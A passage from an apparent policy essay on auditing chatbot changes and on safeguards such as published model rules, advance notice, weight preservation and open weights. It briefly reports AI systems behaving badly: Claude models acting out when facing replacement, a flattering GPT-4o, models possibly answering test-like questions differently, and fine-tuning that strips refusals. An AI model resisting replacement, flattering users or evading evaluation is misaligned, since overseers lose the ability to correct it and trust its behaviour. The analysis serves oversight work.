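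The timing is suggestive, but AI Watchman tracks 52 topic categories across several models, so a few sudden jumps could be due to chance. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. Repeating AI Watchman's 3,121 texts 20 times would take about 62,000 requests per model every week, which explains why they call cost the most immediate obstacle.

For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot through the chat windows ordinary users see. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked each to score 40 presidential actions from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). The scores were mostly stable. After 25 days, most of the systems' scores differed less from their own earlier scores than from another company's scores on the same day.

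Vasilyev nevertheless found three changes in the services. Mistral's chatbot became more cautious when the company moved users to a new interface. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and gave a later date for the end of its training data, which suggests that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name. On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral. At its highest effort setting, it scored 14% of the actions as zero, compared with no more than 2.5% at other times. The change ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the experiment, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

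Vasilyev chose those five days after seeing the data, and any month of results will include some unusual days. A fairer test compared all the days before the release with all the days from the release onward, because Anthropic, not Vasilyev, had chosen that date. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed at the 5% threshold.

### What an auditor cannot learn from answers alone

Outside observers cannot tell from a change in answers alone which part of the system changed. The New York Times could trace shifts in Grok's answers back to particular system prompts because xAI had published those prompts. Chauvin's team could not tell a new model from new hardware or software, so it asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

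A test also cannot establish intent, since an owner's order and a programming error can produce the same p-value. AI Watchman's results, for instance, cannot show whether GPT-5 refused text about abortion medication because of the Texas bill.

Auditors may also test a different system from the one the public uses. Most work through the API, which is much faster than copying answers from a chat window. But according to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), researchers cannot fully recreate a consumer chatbot through the API, partly because some of the chatbot's settings are secret. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between ChatGPT and the API, although OpenAI presented the two models as identical or nearly identical. An API test would have missed the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, because that update went only to ChatGPT.

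Testing in the chat window solves only part of this problem. Vasilyev started a new temporary chat each time, but a regular user's chatbot may remember the user's job, opinions and earlier conversations. A provider may also give a new version to only some users, as OpenAI did when it tested that update. If a change affects 5% of accounts, an auditor with one account has a 95% chance of missing it. With 20 accounts, the chance is still 36%.

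A provider that wanted to hide a change could try to recognise the auditor's questions and keep answering them as before. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because inconsistent answers elsewhere could expose the trick and do more damage than the change itself. A model might also behave differently on questions that look like a test even if the provider didn't plan it. Kaplan looked for this and found no sign of it, but could not rule it out.

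No test can recover answers that nobody collected. Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 only because of saved conversations, and researchers have lost many other baselines as providers retired models. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) recorded answers from twelve models almost daily, so researchers can still study how those models described the candidates, but only through the questions asked at the time.

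A saved baseline also helps only if it is older than the slant, and Chinese chatbots have their political limits from the first day.

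## Safeguards: published rules, advance notice, kept versions and open weights

Outside tests can show that a chatbot's answers have changed, but they cannot prevent the change or restore the old answers. Providers can make changes harder to hide by publishing the rules for their models, announcing changes in advance and keeping old versions. They can also release a model's weights, after which nobody can change or withdraw the copies users have downloaded.

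### Published rules

When a provider publishes how its model should behave, anyone who gets a strange answer can check whether it breaks a rule. OpenAI has done this since 2024 in its Model Spec. Anthropic replaced its constitution for Claude with a new one in January 2026. (xAI publishes many of Grok's system prompts, which are actual instructions rather than a description of the intended behaviour.)

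OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the company's models to steer users towards the models' own agenda, including by leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial subjects. If someone asks whether the wealthy should pay more tax, the model should present arguments for and against. OpenAI also committed to being open about significant changes it makes to a model's behaviour through system prompts or because of local laws. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company promises never to use system prompts in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

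The line about Musk and Trump in Grok's February 2025 prompt would clearly have broken such a promise. The promise might not stop a determined owner, but an employee could cite it when refusing to write a line like that.

These promises cover ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, but not software that other companies build on its models. For example, a developer may tell the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that people using the chatbot may not know about the instruction. OpenAI also makes an exception for legal compliance when it adapts ChatGPT to particular countries. A government could therefore change ChatGPT's political answers by passing a law, though OpenAI has promised to disclose significant changes.

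Anthropic goes further on the abuse of power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes a passage of Anthropic's constitution for Claude under which Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. Claude must also never help a group trying to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the economy or the military, according to *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*. On ordinary politics, Anthropic wants people across the spectrum to see Claude as fair.

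That last aim applies to far more conversations than a ban on recommending candidates would. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

The clause on illegitimate power addresses one of the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described, in which the head of an AI company uses its models to take control. But because the company also trains the models, an insider who wanted a loyal version could train one without the clause and leave the public constitution unchanged. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that the document covers the company's main, generally available models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

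Companies can also rewrite their rules, so a record of changes is important. OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Spec and revised it twice in the second half of 2026, on August 18 and October 29. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October revision organised the rules around five values, such as honesty and human agency, and dropped most of the guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the section containing OpenAI's promises to the public had not changed, but that the company had weakened a rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions by letting users override it.

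OpenAI lets any employee propose changes, and a group drawn from several departments approves them. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic does not specify who must approve changes to its constitution. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for training Claude rather than a binding statement or a source of legal liability. A user would probably have little ground to sue just because a chatbot broke one of these rules.

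A bigger weakness is that publishing a rule does not make a model follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI says such failures can happen because training lags behind a new rule, accidentally teaches the opposite or leaves out unusual situations. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

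OpenAI has since published a set of tests that covers as much of the Spec as possible. It found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures do not measure how often the models break rules in everyday use, because the tests are not a random sample of users' questions. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, since OpenAI judged it by rules written after its training.

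The company wrote both the rules and the tests. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* divides the evidence available to outsiders into observations of a model's behaviour and information about how the developer trained and checked it. Both kinds have significant gaps. Outsiders can repeat a behavioural test, but only the developer can show them that nobody trained the model towards different rules.

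### Notice and outside review

OpenAI now tends to give ChatGPT subscribers more notice before removing a model than the 15 days it gave for GPT-4o. In May 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements. In November, it gave 30 days for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Users get less notice of changes to a model that remains available. On October 29, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-6 more concise and less flattering, mainly for people without a paid plan. The change took effect with the announcement, so those users had no time to compare the old and new behaviour. US agencies have better terms, because their contractors must now try to give them a trial period for major new versions.

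Advance notice would be more useful if someone independent also checked the important changes. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, on the OECD's website, describes a study in which the research group The Future Society tried to measure how many updates might warrant such a check. The group collected 143 changelog entries published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025, and sorted them into eight types. It then compared each type with the sources of large-scale risk recognised in the EU's AI rules.

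By this measure, 61.1% of the updates could increase such risks, while only 4.8% focused on improving safety or security. The 61.1% includes updates that added features (such as web search in Mistral's chatbot), improved abilities or brought a model to more people, whether or not anything went wrong. The study therefore shows that potentially important updates are common, but not that most updates are dangerous.

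The group proposes more oversight for riskier changes:

- An update that expands a model's abilities, adds a feature or brings the model to a new platform would require a full risk assessment.
- A minor improvement or a new tool for developers would need a simpler assessment, or none.
- Regulators and companies would encourage updates that improve safety.

It also recommends standard public documentation of every change and continued monitoring afterwards. A public record of every change would have helped Claude Code's users, who spent weeks complaining about faults that the release notes mostly did not mention. But Anthropic could not have documented the deletion of old reasoning, because it was an accidental effect that the company did not know about.

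The proposal might also have let the flattering GPT-4o update through. OpenAI presented it as an improvement in personality and intelligence, so the company could have classified it as minor. Political changes raise the same problem, because one sentence in a system prompt can change a chatbot's answers about immigration without adding any ability. A better rule would consider how many people use a system and how much its answers change, as well as what the developer calls the update.

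The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation current, and developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these requirements and that developers can use to show compliance. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model in the most powerful category. Before releasing a change that would materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, it must repeat the assessment and update the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

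The risks that signatories must assess include harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. Training a chatbot to deceive voters might qualify, but giving it a slight slant on taxes probably would not. The reports go to regulators, so users may not learn of a change even if the developer has assessed it properly.

By December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

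Schiff's bill would have required officials to decide on Claude Fable 5 before its launch, rather than ordering restrictions three days later. Customers would not have started using a model that then became unavailable in an evening. A law could also specify the grounds for blocking a model and the company's right to object, both of which were missing from the Commerce Department's private letter.

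But a regulator that can block models could threaten to do so. The new office would be in the same department that sent the June letter, and a company awaiting approval would have reason to avoid offending the administration. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the regulator to published safety tests and giving companies quick access to a court.

### Kept versions

If a provider keeps every old model, people can still check what a model did after the company stops offering it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. According to *On model weight preservation*, the promise also covers models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company from then on. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* praised the promise as going beyond anything other AI companies had done.

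Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives the loss to users as one reason and safety as another. In tests, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company also worries that retirement might matter to the models, so it now interviews each one about it. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

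However, Anthropic acknowledges on its page about retirements that researchers lose access to models they need for continuing studies, and says only that it "hopes" to make past models publicly available again at some point. After officially retiring Opus 3, it kept the model available to paying subscribers and, on request, to programmers. A company can therefore retire a model from its standard service without ending all access, but Anthropic has not promised to do this for every model.

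A similar promise from OpenAI might help the rejected housing applicant in the earlier example, because a court could order tests on the stored version. It would not have helped the people who missed GPT-4o on February 14, 2026. With access to Grok 3, Timoneda could have extended the comparison with Grok 4.3 beyond abortion.

Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. But researchers do not need continuous access. If a provider ran the eight-chip model from the earlier example one day a month, the chips would cost about $6,900 a year (8 × $3 × 24 × 12), or less than $350,000 for fifty models. Staff and security would add to this, but the total could still be far below the cost of continuous service.

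Access also depends on who grants it. OpenAI reviewed researchers' applications for access when it withdrew Codex, and a company might not welcome a study designed to expose its own political slant. An independent archive could hold copies of models and let courts, regulators and approved researchers test them without asking the provider. The archive would need strong security, because every additional copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. It would also have to store the system prompts, classifiers and router settings.

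### Open weights

Users who download an open-weight model can keep using it without anyone's permission. If a British hospital had built its software on such a model and run it on its own computers, the software would have kept working after the June 2026 order. The developer could have released a new version, but could not have altered the hospital's copy or added a line to its system prompt.

Open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones in ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its index of abilities was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

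*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures how far open models trail closed ones by matching each record-setting open model to the earliest closed model with the same benchmark score. The gap was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Benchmarks may miss some differences that customers care about. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up".

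Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. They can be very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Buying the chips would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but renting them for a day at $3 per chip an hour costs about $1,300, so a newspaper could afford to test the model occasionally.

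Most people would use an open-weight model through a company that runs it for them. Such companies can also make unannounced changes, as monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues suggested. But a customer who distrusts one company can switch to another that runs the same weights, which is impossible with ChatGPT or Claude.

### Retraining a censored model

Open weights also let users try to remove the political limits built into Chinese models. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek R1. For the retraining, experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors, and Perplexity assembled about 40,000 questions in several languages, with factual answers. In Perplexity's own tests, the new model answered sensitive questions and still reasoned about as well as the original.

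Rager and colleagues later tested a smaller version, with 70 billion weights, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). They wrote the opening words of the model's replies to get it to reveal which subjects it avoided, then used those subjects to search for more. The retrained model was mostly free of censorship, but refusals that matched the Chinese government's positions came back in a copy whose weights had been rounded to save memory.

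The retraining had apparently hidden some of the old behaviour without removing it. People with little hardware are especially likely to use rounded copies, so they might get the censorship back without realising it. They should test the exact copy they plan to use. Retraining also replaces one company's judgment about political answers with another's, though anyone can compare the two sets of weights and choose.

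### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up the ability to correct a dangerous mistake. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o and Anthropic could cut off Fable 5, but neither could have done so if copies had been on thousands of private computers. If someone discovers a year after release that a model can help design a biological weapon, the developer can publish a warning, but people who want the weapon will keep the model.

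The developer also loses most of its other defences. A hosted service can block suspicious requests, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. A person with the weights can run the model without a safety classifier, and nobody else sees the requests. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can remove those refusals with further training. Perplexity used further training to remove political censorship, and a criminal could use similar methods to remove a refusal to write malicious software.

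Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists evidence of this danger from October 2026, a report in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and strike before users are protected. A hosted model might be able to do the same, but its provider could try to detect and stop the attack work.

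With a four-month gap, a dangerous capability that appears in a closed model in January may appear in an open one by May, which leaves society little time to prepare. Some of the harm will fall on people who never chose to use the model and who gain little from others' freedom to keep an old chatbot, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker disables.

Supporters of open weights can reply that defenders also benefit. A security team can run the model on its own confidential code without a provider's permission and without the false alarms that frustrated many of Fable 5's users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that letting a few companies control all the strongest models also carries danger. Withholding a model makes less difference if another company has already released an equally capable one.

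That last argument is weak for a frontier model, because no equivalent is yet available, but much stronger for a model that others have overtaken. OpenAI could release GPT-4o's weights today without giving hackers much that newer open models do not already offer. Researchers could then repeat their experiments, and former users could recover a model they valued. But the model would still flatter people, and OpenAI could not add new protections for users in a mental health crisis or withdraw the model again if more people came to harm.
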